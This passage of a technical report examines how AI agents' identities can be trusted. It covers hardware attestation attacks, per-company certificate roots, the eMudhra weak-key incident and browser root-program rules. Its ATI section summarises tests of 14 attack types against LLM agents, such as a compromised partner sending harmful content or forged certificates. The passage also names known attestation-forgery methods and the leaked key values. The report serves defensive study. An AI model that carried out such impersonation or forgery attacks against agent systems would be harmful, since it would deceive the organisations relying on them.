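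The makers did not dispute the results. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that its products are not meant to prevent such physical attacks, and AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no fix. Both companies likewise assume in their documentation that whoever hosts the machine won't tamper with it. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel cannot fix the weakness in existing processors with an update.

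The attacks have since become cheaper. In *DDRop*, De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (September 2026) described a device with $159 of parts that takes one brief visit to install. They used it to forge attestation on Intel TDX and to interfere with protected machines on AMD. An insider, someone in the supply chain or a government with legal powers could get the access needed to install it.

Other attacks need no physical access. *Mior* (2026) shows that someone who controls a host's software can forge valid reports on AMD's SEV-SNP. The way services use genuine reports can also be flawed. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, in which a user could verify a legitimate server and still send data to a compromised one. The researchers tested seven ways of tying a report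 to a connection, and none prevented this.

For the renewal, the most important question is who hosts the agent. A customer that runs its own server has physical access to it and, in a contract dispute, a motive to forge a report. *Attestable Audit* (2026) recommends a host with no reason to cheat either side, and considers large cloud companies natural candidates because they guard their data centres closely. But in this example the provider sells cloud services. If the customer's agent runs in the provider's data centre, the customer has reason to question the report, even if the provider is comfortable with it.

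Some services now check that a machine is in a known data centre, or accept only particular processors. *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that organisations endorse individual machines to supplement the maker's certificate. These measures are sensible, but they require another trust list, this time of hosts.

### How a maker withdraws a compromised key

AMD's design links each signing key to a firmware version, so that an update can retire the old key. In simplified form, the chip calculates a chain of secrets

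$$s_{v-1} = H(s_v)$$

where $s_v$ is the secret for version $v$ and the chain starts from the chip's root secret, $s_{255}$. A hash is easy to calculate but impractical to reverse. Someone who steals the secret for version 5 can therefore work out the one for version 4, but not the one for version 6. AMD can release version 6 and certify the new key, and verifiers can then refuse reports from anything older. The method relies on every verifier to raise its minimum version.

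A versioned key scheme fails if the root secret leaks, because a thief can calculate the whole chain of keys. Shen and Qin extracted that secret from AMD's first generation of SEV-SNP processors, using software alone, and could then forge reports for any firmware version. The attack has two stages. AMD issued a security notice about the first, but replied that the second needed no action because it depended on the first, which exploited a flaw already disclosed. That reply isn't convincing, because versioned keys are meant to keep new reports safe when old firmware turns out to be flawed.

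New firmware doesn't solve the problem Chuang and colleagues found either, since their Intel machines were already up to date. A maker can revoke the certificate of a chip whose key has leaked, but only if it learns which chip that is, so a thief who keeps the theft secret could go on signing reports for a long time.

### A few companies that are hard to remove

If a web CA fails, a website can get a certificate from another and keep the same server. A customer that loses confidence in Intel, however, has to move its agents to different machines, and there might not be enough machines if many customers tried to move at once. Any provider can delete Intel's root from its own list, but it would then reject orders from every agent that relies on Intel's attestation, including those of customers who had done nothing wrong. No organization can remove a chip maker from every verifier's list, and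 the disruption from doing so would make even a serious failure hard to punish.

Intel, AMD and NVIDIA are also all American, which matters to providers or customers elsewhere who worry about pressure from the US government. SC Media reports that researchers and regulators, including Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, question whether confidential computing can deliver digital sovereignty while users must still trust the manufacturer. Accepting several makers' chips gives customers more choice but doesn't make forgery harder, because an attacker needs to defeat only the weakest accepted chip. A provider could require reports from two makers' chips for a very large order, if it could confirm that both reports came from the same machine.

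## The case for each operator choosing its own roots

Under this approach, each operator decides which roots to accept, and nobody keeps a list for everyone. If each customer ran its own certificate authority (CA), a cloud provider could drop a CA that failed and lose only that customer's orders. It couldn't limit its losses to one customer if it dropped a chip maker's root.

The main argument for letting each operator choose its own roots is that the operator bears most of the loss from a mistake. If a provider accepts a forged three-year order, it may reserve capacity that nobody pays for, while a list keeper that approved the forger's CA loses very little. The provider also knows how long it has dealt with the customer and how cheaply it could cancel the service. Li and Xia accordingly have the relying party judge evidence under its own accepted roots and policy. A small provider without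 security staff could pay someone else to check the evidence and still make the decision itself.

The argument is weaker when other people share the loss. If an impostor's agent gets into a system that holds several customers' data, those customers are harmed by the operator's choice of roots, which they had no part in.

Supporters also point out that when each operator chooses its own roots, there is no global authority to capture. Rodriguez (2026), in *Agent Identity URI Scheme*, gives "political capture" as a reason to avoid a single worldwide vocabulary for agents' skills, and the reasoning applies at least as well to roots. An attacker could still bribe an employee to add a false root to one provider's list, but would have to repeat the attack at the next provider.

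Companies already work this way with partners they know, exchanging keys when they connect their systems. Li and Xia propose that partners agree beforehand on which roots they accept and what happens when a service is down. For example, the renewal contract could let the provider hold large orders whenever it can't check whether the customer has revoked its agent's key.

### How two companies exchange keys

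SPIFFE, the standard for identifying running software, has detailed rules for this exchange. It calls the set of names under one authority a trust domain, which could cover all of the customer's agents. The public keys needed to check certificates from that domain are its bundle. Under the rules that SPIFFE publishes, the provider would connect to the customer as follows:

1. The customer publishes its bundle at a fixed web address.
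2. The provider's administrator enters the customer's trust domain name, the address, and the method for authenticating the server there.
3. The provider's software downloads the bundle, stores it under the customer's name and passes it to the programs that check orders.
4. The software looks for changes regularly, every five minutes unless the customer or the provider sets another interval. It adds new keys and drops old ones.
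5. To end the relationship, the provider deletes its copy and stops checking the address.

The relationship runs one way. The customer needs a second one, in the other direction, to verify the provider's software.

An attacker who can change the trust domain name in the settings can impersonate any company. SPIFFE therefore tells administrators to enter the name explicitly rather than let software guess it from the web address. Suppose a hosting company lets its users post files on its site. A user could post a bundle of keys there, and software that guessed the name from the address would accept the user's keys as the hosting company's own.

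SPIFFE also forbids merging bundles. If the provider put 50 customers' keys into one list and accepted any certificate that matched any key on it, each customer could impersonate the other 49. Browsers do use a single list like this for all websites, and accept a certificate from any CA on it.

### Limiting each authority to its own names

Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, has called the ability of any certificate authority (CA) to certify any domain "a major source of risk". The usual remedy is a name constraint, a field in a CA's certificate that restricts the names the CA may certify. Mozilla found that 60% of roots issued certificates under fewer than 11 top-level domains in a year, so many CAs could have accepted a limit with little disruption. After an incident involving the French government's root, that root was restricted to French country-code domains.

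Name constraints nevertheless remained uncommon. *A survey and analysis of TLS interception mechanisms and motivations* (2020) attributes this to weak business incentives for CAs and poor browser support. *Delegation and Revocation, the Missing Links in the Web's Chain of Trust* (2019) describes a loophole in the standard that could let a dishonest intermediate CA issue certificates for any domain despite its constraint.

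A CA that serves outside customers also has reason to resist a tight limit. Mozilla's software once restricted the Turkish government's CA to nine groups of names, such as gov.tr and edu.tr. Wilson (2022), in *KamuSM request to Expand to .tr ccTLD*, reports that the CA was receiving many requests for other .tr names that it couldn't fulfil, and had asked for a wider limit. According to Mozilla's *CA/Additional Trust Changes*, the limit now covers all names under .tr.

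Name limits suit this approach much better than they suited the web, because a company that certifies only its own agents has no outside customers to turn away. The provider can also enforce the limit itself by recording, next to each root, the one company whose agents that root may certify.

### Testing separate authorities in ATI

*Agent Trust Infrastructure (ATI)* applies this idea to AI agents and tests it against attacks. Each company runs one CA for its own agents. Two companies that want to work together swap their CAs' public keys and share nothing else, and there is no root above them. A certificate passes only if:

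- an accepted CA signed it
- it matches the key that signed the request
- the CA belongs to the company named in the certificate
- it has not expired
- nobody has revoked the agent's identity.

ATI also compares an agent's model, tools and standing prompt with approved versions, and applies rules to each tool call. One rule lets outside companies read data but never change it. A cloud provider would have to relax this rule to accept a renewal order, which changes the provider's records.

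The developers simulated eight organisations, each with five agents that worked in university offices such as admissions and financial aid. They used two of the organisations to test 14 types of attack. Most types had 75 trials, with five wordings each run three times on five models. Five other language model runs voted on whether each attack had been stopped.

With no defences, 43% of attacks failed, all because the model itself refused or didn't carry them out. With every check switched on, the figure rose to 84%. The certificate checks, which are the part that concerns roots, raised it from 49% to 61%. They had a much larger effect on the attacks they were meant to stop:

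| Attack | Stopped before certificate checks | Stopped with them |
|---|---|---|
| A compromised partner company sends harmful content | 37% | 93% |
| A CA vouches for another company's agents | 75% | 100% |
| An agent presents a certificate from an unaccepted CA | 56% | 100% |
| An agent presents an expired certificate | 54% | 100% |

The name limit raised the figure in the second row from 75% to 100%. Without the limit, the outcome depended on whether a model happened to refuse the request. In the test that produced the 93%, the receiving company had already revoked the compromised partner. That result shows only that the software refuses a partner known to be bad. It doesn't measure how long a company would take to notice one.

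The experiment also had no version with a shared root, so it can't show that separate roots are safer than a central list. It does suggest that separate roots needn't slow agents down or keep them from completing tasks. The checks took about 174 microseconds per request, and agents completed 92% of ordinary tasks with the checks and 91% without them.

The simulation was much simpler than a real network of companies. All eight organisations ran in one process and wrote to one shared log. The software checked a certificate where a request first entered the network. When the request passed to a second company, the only entry check was whether the second company had revoked the first. In the renewal, the provider would need to run the full check at its own gateway.

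The measurements have weaknesses too. The agents ran on older models, such as GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3 Haiku, and newer ones might refuse more or fewer attacks unaided. Four of the five judges were also models under test, although the judges agreed on 96% of votes. For three attacks, including the one with the wrong CA, the developers measured only the baseline and the deciding check and inferred the other results. On the 11 attacks they measured in full, the share stopped rose from 40% to 80%.

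ATI has no public log, no system for distributing revocations and no hardware root. If a thief stole a customer's CA key, the customer would have no public record of what the thief had certified, and would have to warn each partner separately.

### What a company can still say about itself

With name limits, someone who steals one customer's CA key can place orders only in that customer's name. But the limits don't stop a customer from making false statements about itself. It could sign a false record of an employee's request, or certify that an agent runs a model it doesn't run, and the provider's checks would still pass.

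A provider can tolerate relying on a customer's own root for orders if a contract binds the customer to whatever its agents sign. The contract helps less with claims meant to protect the provider, such as a claim that the agent runs a safety-tested model. For those claims, the provider could require evidence from an auditor or a chip and accept the customer's root only for identity.

Li and Xia would also have each company sign its own account of an action, with neither able to overwrite the other's. Whoever settles a dispute can then compare the two accounts, though both could be wrong.

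### Accepting a stranger's root

A provider can't exchange keys in advance with a company it has never dealt with. Slides for the IETF's *WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* show this problem with a server that receives a credential from an unknown sender. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists this among the field's open research problems. Reid and colleagues note that agents have no widely trusted public issuer comparable to Let's Encrypt.

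In Rodriguez's naming scheme, any organisation can act as a trust root. An agent's name contains its organisation's domain, a description of its work and a unique identifier, as in this shortened example:

`agent://acme.com/workflow/approval/invoice/agent_01h...`

Acme publishes its public keys at a standard address on its website and signs a token that lists what the agent may do. The relying party downloads the keys, checks the signature and confirms that the token's issuer matches the domain in the agent's name. This last check is another name limit, so a stolen Acme key can't be used to sign valid tokens for another company's agents. Acme can also restrict a token to one relying party, which stops anyone from reusing it elsewhere.

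Rodriguez leaves the choice of roots to each relying party and describes three ways to make it:

- It can keep its own list of roots.
- It can let a root it already trusts vouch for another root, within a stated scope.
- It can use a shared set of roots, much like a browser's.

A shared set of roots would again require someone to maintain the list, although the relying party could choose whose list to follow. The scheme provides no way to find unfamiliar roots, and Rodriguez compares the work of running a root to that of running a certificate authority. The prototype's directory ran in memory in a single process, so the tests don't show how the scheme would perform across a real network.

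*WIMSE Trust Domain Discovery* (Schwenkschuster and Rosomakho, 2026), an individual submission to the IETF, proposes a similar way to look up a company's keys from its domain name. As its section "Discovery Is Not Trust" explains, finding the keys establishes which ones belong to the company's domain, but the relying party must still decide whether to accept the company's agents. Keys that the relying party has set up locally take precedence, and discovered keys may not replace them. If an attacker hijacked customer.example, the provider would therefore keep using the keys it received when the relationship began.

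A new customer has no such protection, because both designs download a stranger's keys through DNS and a website certificate. The attackers who took over three country-code registries in September could have published false roots for companies under those domains. A provider that chooses its own roots still depends on registries and web certificate authorities when it first deals with a stranger. Confirming the first key by phone would reduce the risk but make the customer wait.

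### Relying on introductions

A company that the provider already trusts could introduce a stranger. Designs differ on how far such introductions should reach. In *Agent Control Protocol* (2026), authorities that register institutions' keys can recognise each other only through a signed agreement. If A recognises B and B recognises C, A doesn't automatically recognise C. This gives A firm control, but the number of agreements grows quickly as more authorities join.

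Laws and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *PANDA*, allow longer chains. Their system uses a web of trust, in which existing members certify newcomers after checking their identity by some other means, such as a meeting in person. Each agent picks a starting point, called an anchor, and the number of links it will follow. The set of agents it trusts after $k$ links is

$$T^{(k)} = T^{(k-1)} \cup \{x : \text{some } y \in T^{(k-1)} \text{ has certified } x\}$$

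where $T^{(0)}$ contains only the anchor. If the provider's agent anchors on itself and follows one link, it trusts only the agents it has certified. With two links, it also trusts the agents that those agents have certified.

Laws and Nita-Rotaru simulated a network of 1,000 agents, each of which needed certificates from two existing members to join. An agent that followed three links from itself trusted nearly 10% of the network, while one that started from the five founding agents trusted nearly 70%. The wider reach comes from using the founders as shared roots, which gives up much of the independence that operators are supposed to gain by choosing their own.

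A provider can also extend its anchor's reach by following more links, but each link adds people whom the provider has never checked. Under the formula, one certificate is enough to admit an agent. A dishonest agent two links away could therefore certify a thousand fake agents, and a provider that followed three links would trust them all. The simulation didn't test this, because its agents joined and left but never lied. Its reported precision of over 99% means only that nearly all the trusted agents were still running.

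SPIFFE discourages long chains for a similar reason, since a compromise at one link can spread to the next. A provider could limit the damage by accepting orders only from companies it had checked itself, while still following several links for requests to read public prices.

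## The eMudhra key failure of October 2026

eMudhra is a digital identity company in Bengaluru, best known in India for its electronic signatures. In 2018 it asked Mozilla to accept it as a certificate authority (CA). According to MK, in *How eMudhra became part of the internet's trust system*, it pointed to its work for India's income tax department, the goods and services tax system, the army and the government's Digital India program. Mozilla and the other browser makers accepted it. For eight years it was one of roughly a hundred organisations whose certificates every major browser trusted.

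*Indian tech company eMudhra announces withdrawal from certificate business after security incident* (Greig, 2026) reports that eMudhra's certificate business, which used the brand name emSign, brought in 1% of the company's revenue, according to its chairman. But a thief with one of eMudhra's signing keys could have impersonated any website.

### Private keys that fit in one byte

On April 30, 2025, eMudhra held a key ceremony, a scripted procedure in which a CA's staff create its most important keys. eMudhra made keys for 16 intermediates. Eight used elliptic-curve cryptography, and their private keys were all numbers below 256.

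Helme (2026), in *Eight Bits of Trust; eMudhra's CA keys cracked in milliseconds*, explains why this was fatal. In elliptic-curve cryptography, the private key is a whole number $d$, and the public key is

$$Q = dG$$

where $G$ is a fixed point on a curve that everyone uses. Multiplying means adding $G$ to itself $d$ times by the curve's own arithmetic. Calculating $Q$ from $d$ is easy. Working backwards is impractical if $d$ is a random 384-bit number, because there are about $10^{115}$ possibilities. With eMudhra's keys, an attacker only had to calculate $G$, $2G$, $3G$ and so on until the result matched the public key in the certificate, which takes at most 255 steps. Helme recovered all eight keys on a laptop in less than a second.

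| Intermediate | Use | Private key |
|---|---|---|
| EM DV TLS CA - G3B | Websites | 156 |
| EM DV TLS CA - G3C | Websites | 230 |
| EM EV TLS CA - G3B | Websites | 115 |
| EM EV TLS CA - G3C | Websites | 56 |
| EM OV TLS CA - G3B | Websites | 155 |
| EM OV TLS CA - G3C | Websites | 4 |
| EM OV CS CA - G3B | Software signing | 66 |
| EM OV CS CA - G3C | Software signing | 237 |

An attacker could use any of the six website keys to issue a certificate for any domain, and the other two to make malicious software appear to come from a trusted publisher.

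Another CA, Sectigo, had cross-signed all eight intermediates in May 2025, issuing its own certificates for the same public keys. Software could therefore follow a chain to either eMudhra's G3 root or an older Sectigo root. A program that deleted only the G3 root would still have accepted forgeries through the Sectigo root.

eMudhra blamed the ceremony. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick thoughts about the eMudhra incident*, quotes a comment from Naveen Kumar ML, apparently an employee, about a flaw in the script for that day. Free Press Journal's *eMudhra Apologises After Weak Keys Expose Eight Certificate Authorities* (2026) adds that the script made weak keys alongside the intended ones, and Hindustan Times' *How Bengaluru company's key-making error left gaping holes in web security* (2026) reports that staff then used the weak ones by mistake. These accounts fit together if the script produced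 two sets of keys and the wrong set went into the certificates.

### Why nobody noticed for 17 months

A certificate with a weak key looks normal. The public key for $d = 4$ is a valid point on the curve and passes every format check, so the only way to find the fault is to try small private keys.

eMudhra says two independent audits missed the problem. An auditor's report available from emSign, on a separate ceremony for eMudhra's root keys, gives an idea of what such a review involves. The auditor studied the plan for the ceremony, compared the script with industry practice and tested the controls over the keys while staff generated them. These steps check the procedure more than the keys it produces, and an error in a script is easy to overlook.

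eMudhra may have had an earlier warning. On May 29, 2025, a month after the ceremony, it published certificate revocation lists with signatures that didn't verify. Sectigo emailed eMudhra about them on June 3, but eMudhra's mail system quarantined the message, and staff responded only to a second one two days later. In its report to Mozilla (2025), eMudhra attributed the fault to an incorrect key configuration and said it had re-signed the lists with the right keys. The signatures would have failed this way if the signing system held strong keys while the certificates contained weak ones. That explanation is conjecture, but Mozilla's ticket on the 2026 failure links to the earlier fault.

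eMudhra also had a record of smaller lapses. CAs must enter new intermediates in a public database within a week. naveen.ml (2025), in *eMudhra*, admitted to missing this deadline by two days for a certificate made on the day of the ceremony. When the company was late again that November, its report to Mozilla (2025) listed two similar failures from 2024. Late paperwork is no sign of weak keys, but four lapses in 17 months might have justified a closer look at how eMudhra created its intermediates.

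Outsiders came close to finding one of the keys. Hanno (2026) recounts in *How I almost found the eMudhra d=4 Private Key* that Theo Buehler suggested in November 2025 adding a test for small private numbers to badkeys, Hanno's free tool for spotting insecure keys. Hanno already had a script that made keys for values up to 16, and regularly scanned the public database that contained eMudhra's certificates. Adding those few keys to the tool's blocklist would have exposed the intermediate with the key 4 at the next scan, though not the other seven. Hanno instead looked for a method that would cover more values, then spent months on a different flaw.

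A researcher who goes by Wayne eventually found the keys with another tool. Many people have since searched for similar keys elsewhere, but as of December 3, 2026, Hanno knew of no others in real use.

### Why logging protected browsers

Wayne proved the discovery by signing the message "We have a problem here - Wayne" with each of the eight keys. *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), the site that published the proof, argues that nobody could have attacked Chrome, Firefox, Edge or Safari before the report. Those browsers reject a website certificate without timestamps from public logs. The logs contained no certificates from the weak intermediates, so a certificate forged before the report would have had no timestamps.

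"Could not have been attacked" is slightly too strong. An attacker could have sent a forged certificate to the logs, collected the timestamps and used the certificate until someone noticed. The empty logs are good evidence that nobody did this, as long as the log operators kept their promise to publish. The logging requirement covers only website certificates, so the empty logs are not evidence about the software-signing keys.

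Other software had much less protection. Helme lists curl, Python, Node.js, Go, Java and git among the programs that normally rely on a trust list stored on disk and don't check the logs or whether a CA has revoked a certificate. An attacker could have forged a certificate on a laptop, used it once and left no public trace.

Suppose the purchasing agent for the cloud renewal runs on Python, and an attacker controls part of the network between the agent and the provider. The attacker impersonates the provider with a forged certificate. The agent's software accepts the certificate and sends the attacker its access token and the order. It is unknown whether anyone did this between April 2025 and October 2026.

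eMudhra has reported no known misuse, but an attack that leaves no trace would not appear in its records. Cloudflare's *4 real?* (2026) presents the network company's evidence of attempted exploitation. According to AiSeek's *Cloudflare logged about 22,000 TLS handshake attempts using eight weak eMudhra keys* (2026), an automated news summary, Cloudflare made this count over one week and also found a forged certificate that someone had issued less than an hour after Mozilla's announcement. Some of the attempts may have been harmless, since the disclosure site invites people to test their own software against the weak keys. And because Cloudflare finished installing its logging on October 21, its count can't settle what happened before then.

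### From the report to the root removals

Chrome's security team received Wayne's report at 18:05 UTC on October 17, as Google's *Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates* (2026) records. The main events over the next month were:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| October 17 | Wayne reports the keys to Apple, Google, Microsoft, Mozilla and eMudhra. Chrome blocks them that evening, and Firefox follows a few hours later. |
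| October 18 | eMudhra revokes the eight intermediates. |
| October 19 | Apple blocks them on its devices. Maintainers of other trust lists receive a private warning. |
| October 20 | Microsoft blocks them. Mozilla announces the failure and removes the G3 root from its list. Google announces that Chrome will do the same. |
| October 22 | eMudhra announces that it will leave the global website certificate business. |
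| November 7 | eMudhra revokes eight more intermediates from the same ceremony. |
| November 9 | Apple fixes the command-line tools in macOS. |
| November 10 | eMudhra files its full incident report. |
| November 16 | Chrome's cut-off date for new certificates under eMudhra's G1 root. |

Chrome blocked the public keys themselves, so one change covered both eMudhra's and Sectigo's certificates. The change reached users without a browser update or restart. The decision was also unusually easy because the logs contained no website certificates from these intermediates, so blocking them would not take any working website offline.

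Removing the G3 root was more disruptive because certificates from intermediates with sound keys also depended on it. eMudhra initially estimated that customers would have to replace about 30,000 certificates, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

### Who needed a separate update

Most other software keeps its own copy of a trust list and couldn't receive the browsers' blocks. The disclosure site published a table of fixed versions soon after the announcement:

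| Type of software | Fixed | Fix still pending |
|---|---|---|
| Operating systems and their packages | Ubuntu, Debian, Arch Linux, Gentoo, Fedora, Alpine, Chainguard, Homebrew | FreeBSD |
| Python | certifi, pip, uv | |
| JavaScript | Node.js, Electron | Bun |
| Go and Rust | Go, rustls-webpki, webpki-roots | |
| Shared lists and libraries | NSS, curl's CA bundle, Cloudflare's CFSSL trust store | |

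A single developer could need several of these fixes. In Python, the package installers pip and uv each had their own update, as did certifi, which supplies a trust list to other programs. The Node.js and Electron maintainers each fixed three versions that people still use, and Go's maintainers fixed two.

Some maintainers responded quickly. The version number of certifi's fix is October 19, the day of the private warning, and the fixes from curl and Alpine are dated October 20. Apple took longer with some of its software. According to anoni.net's *The eMudhra incident report, macOS fixes and the deadline* (2026), Apple had already protected Safari, Mail and other apps that use its own security framework, but not the copies of git and curl that come with a Mac. Apple fixed those in the macOS update of November 9, three weeks after its first block and 23 days after Wayne's report. Until then,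 Safari would reject a forged certificate that the Mac's command-line tools might accept.

The update also removed five roots from the file these tools use, including G3 and the Sectigo root that had provided the alternative chain.

A fixed version helps only those who install it. Agents often run in containers, which package a program with everything it needs, and a container keeps its old trust list until someone rebuilds it. Brian Fox of the security company Sonatype told Greig that most organisations have no inventory of where their trust lists are. The original intermediates weren't due to expire until April 2040, so a forgotten container or device that ignores revocation could remain vulnerable for more than 13 years.

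### The official accounts in India

eMudhra's chairman, V. Srinivasan, said that the company had revoked the intermediates within 14 hours of their discovery and that there had been no data breaches. He explained the exit from the business by the cost of compliance and its "complexity", and blamed "social media amplification" for the scrutiny. The company apologised and, as webindia123's *eMudhra appoints KPMG to review digital certificate security incident* (2026) reports, hired the accounting firm KPMG as an outside reviewer.

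The revocation was fast, but it came after Chrome and Firefox had blocked the keys, and it didn't protect software that never checks for revocation.

India's IT ministry opened an investigation and accused some social media accounts of "fear mongering". According to IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026), government sources said that the effect on Indian websites was limited and temporary and that eMudhra's electronic signatures under Indian regulation were unaffected. But CERT-In, the government's cybersecurity agency, warned in an October 21 advisory that attackers could use the keys to steal passwords, commit financial fraud and disguise malicious software, according to Kumar's *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* (2026).

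Some Indian government sites stopped working for Firefox users. Mozilla's incident ticket, *eMudhra* (2026), links to complaints that tec.gov.in and udyamregistration.gov.in would not load because the connection was "not secure". Mozilla attributed both problems to the eMudhra failure. Visitors lost access because the sites hadn't yet moved to a certificate that Firefox accepted, and they had no reason to think that anyone was attacking them.

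### Distrust of the remaining root

After the G3 removal, eMudhra still had one root in Chrome, G1. By October 28, a group of US customers with about 30,800 certificates under G3 had moved to new ones under G1. Nobody had found a weak key under G1, but Google and others kept asking how eMudhra generated and stored its keys.

In early November, Google's team announced in the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* (2026) that Chrome would reject any certificate under G1 whose earliest log timestamp was later than November 16, but continue to accept older ones. The team wrote that eMudhra had not answered its questions satisfactorily or convincingly shown that the danger was limited to the known weak keys. Companies could override the limit by explicitly trusting the G1 root on their own machines.

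eMudhra's November 10 incident report further supported Google's caution. The eight other intermediates from the ceremony used RSA, a different type of cryptography, and their keys were not weak. But when staff imported the private keys, the keys passed through the memory of a Python program on an ordinary computer, outside the protected hardware that is supposed to hold them. eMudhra could not show that this met its own published rules. It had already revoked these intermediates on November 7, after root programs brought up the rule.

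The report contains no evidence that anyone copied the RSA keys. eMudhra gave "cessation of operation" as the reason for revoking them, although it had given "CA compromise" for the first eight. A commenter asked why it hadn't chosen "key compromise" again, since it couldn't prove that it had handled the keys properly. eMudhra had not replied by November 14. The objection is fair, because anyone who later reads "cessation of operation" would assume that a business had simply closed.

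Four of the RSA intermediates had issued certificates from May until November 3, so this revocation affected users. InCommon, a certificate service for US universities, announced on November 10 that its G1 issuer was "no longer viable for public trust". It switched to SSL.com and asked universities to replace the affected certificates by the end of November 16. anoni.net infers that InCommon was the large US customer that had just left G3. If so, its members had to replace their certificates twice in about four weeks because eMudhra first moved them to another of its own roots.

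Microsoft scheduled an update for November 16 that would remove four eMudhra roots, including G1, from its Edge browser. Mozilla added a cut-off like Chrome's to Firefox's source code.

People who admit issuers to a trust list could tell from eMudhra's government contracts that it had important customers, but not how carefully it would generate keys seven years later. Two audits of the company missed a problem that an auditor could have caught by testing the finished keys for a few seconds. Browser makers could block unused intermediates within hours, but withdrawing roots that customers relied on took weeks and broke legitimate websites. Someone has to update every copy of a trust list, so an agent with its own copy can keep accepting forgeries long after the browser on the same machine has stopped.

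## How browsers choose certificate authorities, and who checks the browsers

Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla decided how long their browsers would accept eMudhra's certificates, without needing permission from a court or government. People who favour a strong list keeper think the system worked, because someone could act within hours against a company that had passed two audits. Critics object that four private organisations can close a business on another continent and are accountable to nobody outside. Any shared trust list for agents would give similar power to whoever controlled it.

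Each keeper has more power than its share of users suggests, because any one of the four can end a CA's business with public websites. In practice, a secure website needs a certificate from a CA that every major browser trusts, according to Educated Guesswork, a blog on internet security. Few site owners would pay for a certificate that fails in Safari, even if it works everywhere else.

### How a CA gets onto a browser's list

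Mozilla does more of this work in public than the others. Under Mozilla's current policy, version 3.1, a new CA goes through roughly these steps:

1. It generates its root key in front of an auditor. Since July 2026, Mozilla has refused any root whose key is more than five years old when the CA applies.
2. It hires an auditor to check its operations every year from then on, with no gaps, under either WebTrust, the accounting profession's scheme, or the standards of ETSI, a European standards body.
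3. It files its certificates, audit reports and written practices in the Common CA Database, which the root programs share.
4. It makes a case for its own usefulness. Mozilla's *CA/Quantifying Value* (2021) asks for facts and data, and rules out "marketing fluff".
5. It answers questions in a public discussion.
6. A small team that Mozilla has appointed weighs the risk to typical users and decides.

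Mozilla charges nothing to add a root certificate to its list of trusted roots, but according to its *CA/Root CA Lifecycles*, a root typically takes two to three years to get onto the major lists.

Google works from the same database and makes its own decision. If Google changes its policy while an application is waiting for review, the applicant has to check that it meets the new version and resubmit. Both companies keep wide discretion. Mozilla promises a public process for admitting CAs but accepts no obligation to explain the result.

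The keepers rarely inspect a CA themselves, so they depend heavily on the auditors. Mozilla acknowledges in *Improving Transparency and Assurance in the Web PKI* (2026) that ordinary audit reports give only limited visibility into what the auditor tested. For audit periods starting in July 2027 or later, CAs that certify websites must also obtain a Detailed Controls Report, which lists the controls, the tests and the failures. A CA must give Mozilla this report within 30 days of a request but doesn't have to publish it, so the outsiders who found eMudhra's keys would not have seen one.

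### The current rules, and which of them suit agents

Google's *Chrome Root Program Policy, Version 1.8* (2026) took effect in February. Its basic test is whether a CA's certificates provide value to Chrome's users "that exceeds the risk of their continued inclusion". Google judges value mainly by whether the CA is actively issuing website certificates, how many of them are visible on the internet, and how often Chrome relies on them. It publishes no formula for weighing value against risk. Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* cites the test in explaining why Chrome withdrew default trust from Chunghwa Telecom and NetLock in 2025.

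A test like this favours large CAs. Suppose two CAs make the same mistake, and one serves a thousand websites and the other ten million. Both pose about the same risk, since either could certify any domain, but the larger one provides far more value to weigh against that risk. Removing it would also break far more websites.

The more specific rules are easier to compare:

| Rule | Chrome | Mozilla | Would it suit agent evidence? |
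|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of a root | Websites only; phase-out of other roots began in June 2026 | Websites or email, not both; older roots have until the end of 2028 | Yes |
| Age of the key when a CA applies | At most five years | At most five years | Yes |
| Age at which a root loses trust for websites | 15 years | 15 years | Only if old records remain checkable |
| Roots per CA | Two, from September 15, 2027 | No fixed limit | Yes, for CAs that serve other companies |
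| Change of owner | At least 30 days' notice | Notice beforehand, and a public discussion if the risk rises | Yes |

The single-purpose rule is the most useful one for agents. If a root certified only the keys that sign evidence records, a list keeper could remove it without taking any website offline. The keeper could also write rules for evidence without considering their effect on email.

Mozilla introduced the age limit because old roots predate many current rules. For example, the industry rule that an auditor must watch the creation of every website root key dates only from July 2012. That reasoning applies to agents too. But a website certificate only has to work on the day someone visits, while the provider in the cloud renewal may have to prove years later who signed the order. A list for agents would therefore have to keep retired roots available for checking old records.

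Chrome's limit of two roots reduces the number of powerful keys that a thief could target. Even a large CA has to reorganise to meet it. DigiCert (2026) scheduled a move of all its brands to two newer roots for November 12, 2026, after a four-week delay. The limit hardly matters for a company that certifies only its own agents, because there the provider has to worry about the number of companies.

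Google's value test would be awkward for a new agent list because an issuer that nobody has listed has no visible use to show its value. New website CAs can get around this by having an established CA sign their certificates at first. An agent list could admit new issuers for a trial period, limited to the names of a few customers that had agreed to take part.

### A removal for the wrong kind of certificate

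Chrome dropped Firmaprofesional, a Spanish CA, this year, although the company had not put anyone in danger. Google asked CAs to comment on the single-purpose rule in November 2024 and on the next version of the policy in October 2025. Firmaprofesional didn't reply to either request, though it twice confirmed that it had read the final policy and meant to comply. The rule took effect for existing roots on June 15, 2026. On July 10, Google notified the company that intermediates for other purposes, such as time-stamping, still depended on its website root.

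The incident report (clopez, 2026, in *Firmaprofesional*) lists seven such intermediates, none of which had ever issued a website certificate. Google set September 30 as the cut-off for new certificates, and Chrome continued to accept older ones. Firmaprofesional chose not to contest the decision, moved its website customers to DigiCert, and asked the browser makers to remove the root.

Google gave more than a year and a half's notice, which is hard to fault. CAs that did answer such consultations could change the outcome. Google's *Moving Forward, Together* (2026) recounts that Google first proposed a 7-year age limit, then settled on 15 after CAs objected and it had studied the data. But the web has lost an independent issuer, and one of the largest issuers now has its customers. Whoever keeps an agent list could narrow the market in the same way by enforcing reasonable rules.

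### TrustCor and removal without a false certificate

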